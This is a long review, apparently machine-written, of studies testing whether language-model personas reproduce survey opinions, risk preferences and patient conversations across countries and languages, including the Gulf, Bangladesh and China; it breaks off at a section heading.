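Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written trade article, reports about a dozen terms for the personas and more than 50 for people. It also reports that 93 percent of simulated product managers used UX terms, compared with 44 percent of real ones. If those figures are right, the simulation reversed the difference between product managers and their colleagues, since real product managers were 26 points below the overall human figure and simulated ones were 9 points above the overall simulated figure.

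The test has several weaknesses. Even with real people, a sample of 120 would contain fewer different terms than one of 604. The company's software also ran the question as an interview and sometimes reworded it, which Nielsen Norman Group could not control.

Pipeline Mag contrasts this result with that of Chen and colleagues, and suggests that models may flatten differences between jobs while exaggerating those tied to identity. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, question formats and prompts, any of which could have caused the opposite results.

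### The same countries with different descriptions

Chae and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they changed only the personas, not the models or questions. They simulated answers to six World Values Survey questions in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They also simulated answers to a 50-item personality test in three of those countries. For each type of persona, four open models each produced 300 respondents per country.

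Their measure, Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP), starts by calculating how far countries are from their common average:

CD = (1 / |Q||C|) Σ Σ JSD(p₍c,q₎ ‖ p̄₍q₎)

Here p₍c,q₎ is country c's response distribution for question q, and p̄₍q₎ is the average of all the countries' distributions for that question, with each country counting equally. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, summed over |Q| questions and |C| countries. CDP then compares the simulation with people:

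CDP = CD(simulated) / CD(human) × 100%

A result below 100 percent means that the countries are too similar, and one above 100 percent means that they are too different.

| Description in the prompt | CDP across models and surveys |
|---|---|
| Only the country of birth and residence | 184–501% |
| A one-line persona, assigned to the country and expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| The country and about 30 personal attributes | 14–59% |

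These percentages make the distortions look larger than they are, because divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference. Suppose 40 percent of people say yes in one country and 60 percent in another, but a simulation gives 30 and 70 percent. The simulated gap is twice the real one, but CDP is about 415 percent. If we take square roots to undo this effect, 184 to 501 percent corresponds very roughly to differences 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size, and 14 to 59 percent to differences 0.4 to 0.8 times their real size.

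A prompt that gives only a country name may produce nearly uniform answers within each country, which can also raise CDP. If almost every simulated Kenyan answered 2 and almost every simulated German answered 3, the divergence would be very large even though the averages were only one point apart.

With this prompt, two of the models overstated Kenya's divergence from the average by a factor of five to six, compared with about three for the United States. But Llama 2 placed India closer to the average than the real survey does.

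The detailed personas had the lowest ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, so a researcher who relied on that measure would usually have chosen the method that erased the most national difference. To show why this can happen, Chae and colleagues replaced each country's human answers with the six-country average. This removed all differences between countries but produced an error of only 0.022 on the World Values Survey questions, compared with a typical 0.235 for the simulations. The models' other errors were so large that losing every national difference would barely have affected the score.

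Chae and colleagues caution that the method with 30 attributes did not match those attributes to the persona's country. Kenyan and German personas drew their religion, income and values from the same list, so they may have been too similar before a model answered anything. The result is therefore a reason to avoid generic detail, but it does not show that accurate detail about Kenyans would have the same effect.

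CDP also doesn't measure the direction of differences between countries. If a simulation swapped the answers of Kenya and Germany, the score would stay the same. A CDP near 100 percent is only useful if a separate check shows that the right countries differ in the right direction.

### Who could be harmed?

Wang and colleagues argue that using personas to speak for groups can harm them. They note that relatives and carers have often advocated medical treatment for autistic people, many of whom would prefer better accommodations and less stigma. This shows that outsiders can get a group's priorities wrong, with serious consequences. The evidence so far is that some personas' answers resemble those of outsiders. Wang and colleagues did not study a case where an organisation hurt someone by acting on such answers.

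A second concern is that uniform personas hide people whose experience is unusual for their group. A generic persona of a woman, for example, may miss how Black women's lives differ from white women's. The evidence that personas lack variety is strong. Cheng and colleagues also cite research linking neglected differences within groups to medical misdiagnosis, but that research is about medicine in general, not simulated patients.

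Wang and colleagues also worry that prompts based on identity encourage people to see race or gender as a fixed essence. When GPT-4 commented on a friend's post as a Black woman, its replies included "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey". When it commented as a white man, it wrote "Hey buddy". These replies are clearly stereotyped, but the study did not test whether reading them changes anyone's beliefs.

The harm to businesses and public agencies is easier to estimate. Chen and colleagues calculated how often personas would point a team to the wrong group, though no real team made decisions this way. An agency could waste money addressing a difference between groups that does not exist, or overlook a real one. Pew and Ratto found larger errors for some minority groups, so such mistakes could harm those groups more.

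However, minorities are not always the hardest to simulate. In the study of musical taste, the personas were slightly less accurate for white, richer and more educated respondents, and the outsider effect on the question about identity was most consistent for white people. Wang and colleagues consider the same error more harmful for groups that others have long spoken for, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge the harm.

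They expect similar harm well beyond the American groups they tested. They note that 37 percent of the world's population had never used the internet as of 2021, and that some cultures pass on much of their knowledge by speech rather than writing. Models have less text by these people to learn from, and may depend even more on what outsiders have written about them.

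## How far does naming a country move a model towards that country's opinions?

When a prompt names no country, most language models give answers to value surveys that are closest to those of people in rich Western countries. Naming a country usually moves the answers towards those of the people who live there, but not far. In the most detailed recent comparison, asking four models to play a person from a given country closed only 6 to 16 percent of the gap between their answers and human ones, and asking them to predict that person's answer closed 6 to 21 percent. Asking the question in the country's language, without naming the country, brought little or no improvement.

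### When the prompt names no country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the rest from the World Values Survey. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's models. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. Their similarity score was 1 minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the questions.

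The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But they can differ widely even from answers in the most similar countries. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

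*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers were less similar to those of more distant nations (a correlation of −0.70). GPT was also an outlier from every human population on some of the patterns that separate countries, so "American" is only a rough description of its answers.

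Atari and colleagues also asked GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". The model mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do, while people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. Asking for an "average person" is therefore not culturally neutral.

Newer models have similar defaults. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and found that most favoured American values when the prompt specified no culture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models and found that their answers leaned towards those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whichever country a model came from. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. A country whose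 people also choose the middle of the scale would match many of the neutral answers even if it shared no particular value with the models.

### Adding a country's name

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested whether naming a country changes a model's default answers. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, all in English. The models answered first as "an average human being" and then as an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. For every model except GPT-3, the researchers averaged the answers over ten wordings, such as "typical person" and "world citizen". They measured how far each model's position on the map was from the country's.

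Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance by 35 percent, from 2.42 to 1.57. The reduction was 39 percent for GPT-4 and 35 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, but only 12 percent for GPT-3 and 16 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Results for individual places differed greatly, as these figures for GPT-4o show.

| Place | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
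| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Average of all places | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o's default answers were already very close to Finland's, and telling it to answer as a Finn moved them further away. Perhaps naming Finland brought out what people write about that country in particular, and the model overshot Finns' actual views. That would fit the finding by Chae and colleagues that a country label on its own can exaggerate national differences. These figures can't confirm it, however, because they show the distance between the answers but not the direction. Overall, naming the country improved GPT-4o's match for 71 percent of places.

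Tao and colleagues' result extends beyond OpenAI's models. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the procedure on models that anyone can download and found that naming a country had the same effect. In Luther and Brown's test, which used a different questionnaire, seven of the eight models moved closer to the country named. The models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

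### Four ways to mention Jordan

A prompt can mention a country without asking the model to play anyone. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four ways of asking the same question:

- **Language only.** The question appears in the local language and names no country.
- **User.** The prompt adds "I am from Jordan."
- **Persona.** The prompt adds "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
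- **Prediction.** The prompt adds "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

They used 101 questions from the latest World Values Survey and 13 pairs of a language and a country:

- Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco
- English in Britain, Kenya and the United States
- Spanish in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico
- French in Canada, Hindi in India, Russian in Russia and Chinese in China.

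For the three prompts that mention a country, the human answers came only from people interviewed in one language in that country, so "India" means people interviewed in Hindi and "Canada" people interviewed in French.

Wedgwood and colleagues measured the distance between the model's answer and the human response distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered answers, they used the Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the answer scale. The starting distance was that of the model's answer to the plain question in English. For GPT-5.4, it averaged 0.344 on the questions the model answered with a persona, and the persona prompt reduced it by 0.031, or 9 percent. Prediction reduced a starting distance of 0.343 by 0.073, or 21 percent. The table gives the percentage reductions for all four models, with a minus sign where the answers moved further from the human ones.

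| Model | Language only | User | Persona | Prediction | Distance left after prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% | 0.283 |

Prompting for a prediction worked better than prompting with a persona in all 13 language-country pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 11 for Qwen and 7 for Claude. All four models now have successors, so the exact percentages may be out of date, but the difference between the prompts matters for study design.

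Part of that difference probably comes from the scoring. The models gave a single answer to each question for each prompt and language-country pair, and the researchers compared it with the answers of a whole population. A single answer can't match a population that disagrees. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choose answers 1 to 4. The best single answer is 2, with a distance of 0.27. A model that perfectly played a randomly chosen member of this population would pick each answer as often as people do, and its average distance would be 0.36, which is worse than if it had always predicted answer 2.

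The same limit meant that no model could have closed the whole gap, so the percentages look smaller than they would on a fairer scale. This may be one reason why Tao and colleagues found larger reductions, since they compared average positions, which a model can match exactly. They also used ten questions chosen because they separate countries well, while the 101 questions include many on which knowing the country helps less in predicting the answer.

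Scoring probably doesn't explain everything, though. The prediction prompt changed GPT-5.4's answers by an average of 0.261, compared with 0.193 for the persona prompt. Researchers who only want a country's typical answer should probably ask for a prediction, but those who want to simulate a population with varied opinions would still have to test whether repeated predictions vary.

### Religion improved and trust did not

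The improvement depended heavily on the subject. With the prediction prompt, the distance on questions about religion and science fell by 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen and by 0.175 for Gemini. Claude's clearest improvement was also on these questions. GPT-5.4's next largest improvements were on work and the economy (0.111) and morality (0.076). The questions with the largest improvements included those about belief in God, choosing between freedom and security, choosing between environmental protection and economic growth, and worries about war or terrorism.

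Naming a country barely improved the models' answers about trust in institutions, the fairness of elections, corruption and the essentials of democracy, or made them worse. Qwen's answers moved slightly away from people's on both democracy and trust. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in institutions in India and missed the unusually high trust that people reported in China. It also portrayed Argentinians and Colombians as more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, when they are less optimistic.

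Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models do best on values widely known to differ between countries, which resembles Ma and colleagues' explanation for the errors in musical taste. A model can't infer how far Jordanians trust their courts from a general impression of Jordan as religious and traditional. A researcher who checked a simulation of a country only on religion could easily conclude that it was accurate enough to study attitudes to government.

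The models also refused some questions, or hedged so much that the researchers could not extract an answer. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4 gave usable answers to 96.7 percent of questions, Qwen to 96.3 percent, Claude to 92.7 percent and Gemini to 79.0 percent. Gemini's refusals were concentrated in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, in Russian and Hindi. Claude's were fewer and mostly in Arabic. The distances cover only the questions a model answered, so Gemini's good result leaves out about a fifth of the questions. More of the missing answers concern Arab countries than Western ones. If models are more likely to refuse sensitive questions, the missing answers may also be among the hardest to get right.

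Models built for a particular language did not consistently do better than general models. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais in Arabic, YandexGPT in Russian and Airavata in Hindi. With the prediction prompt, Jais moved away from the human answers by an average of 0.022 in the three Arab countries, where all four general models moved closer. Airavata moved 0.031 closer in India, about the same as Claude but much less than GPT-5.4 (0.093) or Gemini (0.108). YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when both were prompted to answer as a Russian, but worse than all four general models with the prediction prompt. The versions of Jais and YandexGPT tested had only 8 billion parameters each, so their results are weak evidence of what a large model trained mainly on Arabic or Russian could do.

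### Large improvements, large errors

With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen all improved most on Jordan. Their improvements on Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. They improved least on Britain, Canada and the United States. For GPT-5.4, the distance fell by only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States, and for Qwen it grew for all three.

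Naming the country can improve the answers more for Jordan than for Britain and still leave the simulation of Jordanians worse. Improvement is the distance before the country is named minus the distance afterwards, so a country that starts far away has more room to improve. If the distance falls from 0.45 to 0.33 for one country and from 0.25 to 0.24 for another, the first improves twelve times as much, but its simulation is still much worse. The models' default answers are already fairly close to those of many Western countries, and the remaining differences are small and specific. For Jordan, just making the answers more religious removes a large error.

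Naming a country improved Claude by 6 percent and Gemini by 20 percent. Claude had started closer to people's opinions, so the two models ended at almost the same distance from them, 0.293 and 0.291.

Naming a country can also move answers in the right direction but too far. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no country named, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, this rose to 73.9 percent. About 31 percent of Russians chose that answer, so the error on it grew from 30 points to 43. The model gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians chose it. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, which are real influences in Russia but a poor guide to how many Russians hold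 this view.

In other cases, the answers move partly in the right direction and partly in a wrong one. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns only a probability for each permitted answer and never writes text. It answered 24 questions as 12 Saudi personas and 12 matching American ones. The questions came from a survey by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The researchers compared the difference between the two groups with the difference between the countries' published scores.

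In English, JEV's answers covered 87 percent of the published difference along its direction, but they also moved in other directions, so the simulated difference was wrong by 62 percent of the size of the published one. In the same way, a walker who needs to go 100 metres north but goes 87 metres north and 61 metres east ends up about 62 metres from the destination.

Most of that sideways movement came from one dimension, long-term orientation. Saudi Arabia scores 10 points above the United States in Hofstede's figures, but JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones. The Saudi personas expressed much more national pride and gave more importance to doing a service to a friend, both of which lower the survey's long-term orientation score. They also scored 43 points below the American personas on indulgence, compared with a gap of 16 points in Hofstede's figures. Both errors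 look like exaggerated stereotypes of Saudi Arabia.

Hofstede's scores for the two countries come from different people, periods and versions of the survey, so they are only a rough standard. The gap between the two measures remains with another published Saudi profile, where JEV covered 104 percent of the difference but was still wrong by 69 percent.

### Asking in the local language

Someone who writes in Danish probably lives in Denmark, so a model might give answers closer to Danish opinion when asked in Danish. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, using prompts in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese that named no country. The prompts asked a model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write down their replies. The researchers then calculated the share of imagined people in favour of each topic and compared it with real surveys.

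The study tested three OpenAI models and three of Google's Gemma models. In Dutch, five of the six matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion, and in Danish, three matched American opinion better than Danish opinion. In English, all six matched American opinion better than the combined opinion of the English-speaking countries. In Portuguese, none matched American opinion better than opinion in Portugal and Brazil. The highest correlation between simulated and real opinion was only about 0.4.

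Models with better language skills did not reliably match local opinion better. Among the Gemma models, those with higher language test scores were a closer match in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the higher-scoring models were a worse match. A model's consistency when asked about the same topic again predicted a good match better than its language scores did. All these models are old, and three of the four languages are European with plenty of written text, so the study can't show what happens in Amharic or Bengali. But if using Dutch is not enough to make a model give Dutch opinions, there is little reason to expect more from languages with less text.

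Durmus and colleagues had found much the same in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. For example, they asked their model whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests. It answered in favor of free speech when asked in Turkish, but when asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it chose government restrictions, as did 57 percent of Turkish respondents. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the results in general, since native speakers gave samples of the translated questions average ratings of 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5.

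*LLMs and Cultural Values* compared naming a culture with prompting in its language, across 11 languages. Naming the culture improved the match more, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Asseri and Asseri found that prompting in Arabic could weaken the effect of naming a country. In Arabic, JEV covered 62 percent of the published difference between Saudi Arabia and the United States, compared with 87 percent in English. They mixed the two languages in one prompt and traced the drop mainly to the language of the questions, and less to that of the persona's description. The overall error was about the same in both languages, because the Arabic answers moved less in the right direction but also less in other directions.

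Changing the language changes a model's answers, but the changes seem to have little to do with what speakers of that language think. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments varied between languages without preserving the moral differences between countries, and that the judgments matched those of people in WEIRD countries best. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested whether shifts in a model's political neutral point across 16 languages followed the speakers' values in the World Values Survey. It found no significant relationship on any of 14 topics after correcting for the number of tests. With only 16 languages, however, the study could not have detected a relationship unless it was strong.

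Language is also a vague cue to country, since a question in English could come from Accra or London, and one in Arabic from Amman or Casablanca. Researchers therefore need to name the country, and can choose the language for other reasons, such as matching the wording that human respondents heard.

### Would any extra words do?

Adding "Ghana" to a prompt may change a model's answers simply because models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. An irrelevant detail, such as a house number, might change the answers just as much. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) compares this possibility to the placebo effect, in which patients feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient.

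*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* tested four models with cues that were related to culture and cues that were not. Two of its datasets were supposed to depend on culture, and two were supposed to be neutral, including MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not GPT-4, varied significantly on both kinds of dataset. At least some of this variation was noise, because a person's culture should not change the right answer to a chemistry question.

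Stronger models may have less of this problem. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested placebo descriptions on a different task, in which GPT-4o and Claude labelled texts as particular people would, and found no notable difference from using no description. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that a poor result may reflect a hard task or the text generation settings rather than a bias against a culture. They therefore also reverse the task, asking the model to recognise a group instead of writing as one of its members.

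As a partial check for noise, Wedgwood and colleagues' results show that changing only the language moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average, more than half as far as the persona prompt did, without bringing them closer to people's answers. The size of a change is therefore poor evidence that a persona works, and researchers have to check whether the answers moved towards those of the people it is meant to represent.

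Naming a country can move a model's answers closer to that country's opinions even if the model knows nothing about them. Suppose people in a country are spread evenly over a five-point scale and the model's default answer is 1. The distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5. Any cue that pushes the answer to 3 reduces the distance to 0.3, even if the cue is unrelated to the country. A stricter test would also give the model the wrong country's name, and check that "Jordan" brings its answers closer to Jordanians' answers than "Colombia" does.

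### An accountant from nowhere

Many personas include an occupation, and some include little else. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with 234 occupations instead of countries. Five downloadable models answered the ten questions as, for example, "an average human being working as an accountant". The researchers then placed each occupation on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

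The occupations moved the answers in recognisable ways. Designers, therapists and community organisers were close to Protestant Europe, which strongly emphasises self-expression. Auditors, insurance underwriters and cybersecurity analysts had more secular and less self-expressive values, which put them nearer to the map's Confucian group. Pastors moved towards traditional values and police officers towards the middle of the map. But most occupations stayed in or near the Western part of the map, and none came close to the centre of the African-Islamic group or of the West and South Asian group.

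A language model helped compile the list of occupations, and Eren and colleagues had no survey of real accountants or pastors to compare with the models' answers. Their results therefore show what the models associate with each job, not what people in those jobs believe. People in the same job would also differ between countries, and a pastor in Accra may have less in common with one in Stockholm than the job title suggests.

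Other personal details can matter as much as the country. In Asseri and Asseri's test, changing a persona's age shifted JEV's answers about as much as changing its nationality, and gender made more difference for Saudi personas than for American ones. Abels and colleagues describe a person's values directly, so that the model depends less on its associations with the country's name. A persona should at least name the country. If a description of a 34-year-old Protestant saleswoman in Ghana leaves out Ghana, the model will probably answer as a saleswoman somewhere in the West.

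## What has been found when personas were tested in non-Western societies?

Personas have passed some tests outside the West. In three Gulf states, they ranked government policies by popularity in much the same order as people did, and models do comparatively well on an African opinion survey. Personas are worse at reproducing how much people disagree, how people choose between gambles, and how members of minorities would answer. Researchers have hardly tested personas for many large populations, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that personas fail there.

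### Government policies in the Gulf

Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond WEIRD*, surveyed people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. They then gave the same survey to synthetic participants with similar demographics and attitudes, simulated by GPT-4, a model now several generations old.

On average, the synthetic answers were reasonably close to the human ones in all three countries. But across the full set of questions, human and synthetic answers tended to correlate less strongly in the two Gulf countries. When real support differed between two proposals there, simulated support was less likely to differ in the same way.

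In all three countries, the personas tended to be more progressive and more financially literate than real people, though less so in the Gulf. *Generative AI to augment behavioral research*, a summary of the work from the consultancy Strategy&, where several of the researchers work, adds that GPT overestimated support for policy proposals more in the United States and underestimated it more in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Both findings can be true if the Gulf errors went in both directions. For example, if the errors on three proposals were +12, +6 and −15 points, they would average +1, and the personas would look slightly too progressive overall while greatly understating support for one proposal. A ministry that relied on them might drop a policy the public would have accepted.

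The researchers also tested interventions meant to change reported behavior, and these affected people and personas differently. Strategy& concludes that GPT could help gauge reactions to a possible policy, but that it is too early to use it to test interventions.

*Synthetic Policymaking* reports a more favourable result for the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It compared people's views on existing and possible policies with those of personas run on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. The personas closely matched people on whether they favoured a policy and on which policies they favoured most. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5. Even a prompt that described only the country worked well for policy support.

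That last finding is convenient for researchers, but it doesn't show how much the models know about the Gulf. People in most countries probably prefer a subsidy to a fine, so a model could rank many policies correctly without any local knowledge. Testing the personas with the wrong country's name would help to show whether the models rely on such knowledge.

All the models also gave a narrower range of answers than people did. If 65 percent of the public supports a policy and 90 percent of personas do, the personas correctly show majority support, but a government relying on them would expect less than a third of the actual opposition.

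### Explanations from Bangladesh

The gap was much wider in Bangladesh, but the test there did not measure opinion. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds used 100 questions developed by a sociologist, 40 on politics and 30 each on gender and religion. Subjects included the 1971 Liberation War, land disputes and the July 2024 uprising.

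The researchers created eight personas: a man, a woman, a Muslim, a Hindu, a Christian, a Buddhist, and a supporter of each of the two main parties, the Awami League and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). Each prompt contained only a label, the country, and an instruction to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. Seven models answered the questions, as did Bangladeshis who identified with each label. Three Bangladeshi annotators then rated each answer as good or bad by majority vote.

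The annotators marked about 87 percent of the human answers as good. The best model, GPT-5, scored 61.7 percent and the weakest, AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, scored 37.3 percent. The main text defines a good answer as one that fully answered the question, while the appendix describes the labels as full or partial agreement. The scores therefore measure how full and convincing an explanation was more than whether Bangladeshis hold that view. Annotators could mark a thorough answer as good even if few Bangladeshis would give it. They could also give a bad mark to a realistic persona who had no interest in constitutional history.

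One question was about who was the "Father of the Nation" and who had declared independence. The human BNP supporter accused the Awami League of distorting history and named Major Ziaur Rahman as the true proclaimer. GPT-5's BNP persona was far milder. It called the Awami League's Sheikh Mujibur Rahman an important figure, objected to anyone monopolising the title, and credited the war to millions of Bengalis. The annotators rated this answer poorly, which seems fair for a persona meant to be a party supporter. But they also gave a poor rating to GPT-5's Awami League persona, which made nearly the same claims as the human Awami League supporter, so it is unclear exactly what they were judging.

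Political and religious personas had some of the lowest scores. Jamba scored 26.7 percent as a Buddhist and 25 percent as a supporter of a political party, though the paper's main text and appendix disagree about which party. The lowest human score was 75 percent. Buddhist personas generally did worst, but not every minority persona did badly. For example, GPT-5 scored 66.7 percent as a Christian, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek scored 53.3 percent as a Muslim, even though Muslims are the country's large majority. Most models did worse as a woman than as a man.

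These comparisons are imprecise because they use only 30 questions on gender and 30 on religion. A score of 60 percent on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 18 points, so GPT-5's scores of 73.3 percent as a man and 60 percent as a woman could differ by chance. The overall gap between people and models is too large to be due to chance, but the total of 2,080 answers works out to one human answer per question for each persona, so the human benchmark may depend heavily on who took part.

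The models' answers were also more cheerful than people's. Prama and colleagues scored both using a dictionary that rates words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), and the models averaged 5.99 while people averaged 5.60. The models used words such as "harmony", "rights" and "support" more often, and "violence", "corruption" and "failure" less often. The researchers call this a Pollyanna bias, after the always optimistic heroine of a children's novel.

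This kind of dictionary ignores context. For instance, it counts "liberation" as a happy word, although in Bangladesh the word often refers to a war. But the result fits what Li and colleagues found in invented American biographies, which also left out hardship. Cheerful personas are a particular problem in studies of political violence or religious conflict, where researchers need to hear about grievances.

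### Taxi drivers who would not gamble

Another test in Bangladesh compared choices, which are easier to score than explanations. Song, Liu and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, 2025) used lottery games that people had already played in Sydney, Hong Kong, Nanjing and Dhaka, where the players were taxi drivers. They had GPT-4o and o1-mini, both now old, play the same games using personas with each player's age, gender, education, income and city.

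The researchers summarised the choices with a standard formula for how much a payoff is worth to someone:

U(x) = x¹⁻ʳ / (1 − r)

Here x is the payoff and r is the person's aversion to risk. Someone with an r of 0 always takes the option with the higher average payoff, and someone with a higher r will give up more money for safety.

| City | Players | People's r | GPT-4o's r | o1-mini's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
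| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

In the Dhaka game, the safer option paid 8 or 6 and the riskier one paid 20 or 1. The chance of the higher payoff was the same for both options and rose in steps of 10 percentage points. According to the formula, a driver with the average human r takes the riskier option once that chance reaches 40 percent, while a persona with GPT-4o's average r takes it only at 60 percent. At 50 percent, the persona still chooses the safer option, which pays 7 on average, over the riskier one, which pays 10.5.

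The personas were too cautious in every case except o1-mini's in Hong Kong. GPT-4o's largest error was in Sydney, so this failure was not specific to non-Western cities. The spread of the answers is better evidence of a cultural problem. The simulated distributions had much the same shape in all four cities, while the human ones differed and sometimes nearly had two peaks. Song and colleagues conclude that the models apply a generic attitude to risk everywhere. Their procedure may have added to the uniformity, since they ran each choice three times and kept the majority answer.

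The Dhaka personas also had little to distinguish them, because all the drivers were men without degrees and their incomes were similar. The description given to the model did not say that they drove taxis. Taxi drivers, whose daily income from fares is uncertain, may well view risk differently than other men of the same age and education.

The researchers repeated the test for Hong Kong and Nanjing with prompts in Chinese, which was closer to the players' everyday language. Both models' results moved further from the human figures in both cities. The change was small in three of the four cases, but GPT-4o's r for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, compared with 0.13 for people. This agrees with the earlier finding that prompting in the local language does not reliably bring a model's answers closer to those of local people.

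### A new nationality with the same life story

In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) tested changing a persona's nationality as well as its language, while keeping the rest the same. Their personas were simulated patients, which developers use to train and check mental health software where real records are scarce or private.

Xu and Abdullah started with 12 English personas that earlier researchers had validated for clinical use. Each had a score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire that measures the severity of depression. Xu and Abdullah made American, Chinese, Bangladeshi and Indian versions of these personas, which spoke English, Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi respectively. The rest of the prompt stayed the same and in English, including the symptoms, life history, social circumstances, communication style and use of social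 media.

GPT-4o-mini, acting as a therapist, held five short conversations with each persona. Other models then read the conversations of two personas at a time and judged which one was more depressed, for 66 pairs in each language. The table shows how often each judge was right, excluding ties.

| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
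| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Every judge did best in English, and the kind of mistake also changed with the language. DeepSeek-R1-8B made one error in English, mixing up two patients in the same severity category. In Bengali it made 22 errors, 17 of them between patients in different categories, which could matter for treatment.

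Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing nationality and language does not reliably preserve the signs of depression. They acknowledge that they could not separate the quality of the conversations from the ability of the judges, and the Bengali results suggest that the judges caused much of the problem. GPT-4o-mini ranked 61 of the 66 Bengali pairs correctly, only two fewer than in English, so most of the signs must have been there for a capable judge to find. The Mandarin and Hindi results are better evidence that the conversations themselves changed, because all five judges lost at least 7 points in both languages.

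No clinician or native speaker checked the conversations, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The test also measures only severity. A simulated patient could seem as depressed in Bengali as in English and still describe the illness in a way that no Bangladeshi would. People in different cultures express depression differently, and a translated American life story gives the model little information about those differences.

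### Chile, and two surveys of whole regions

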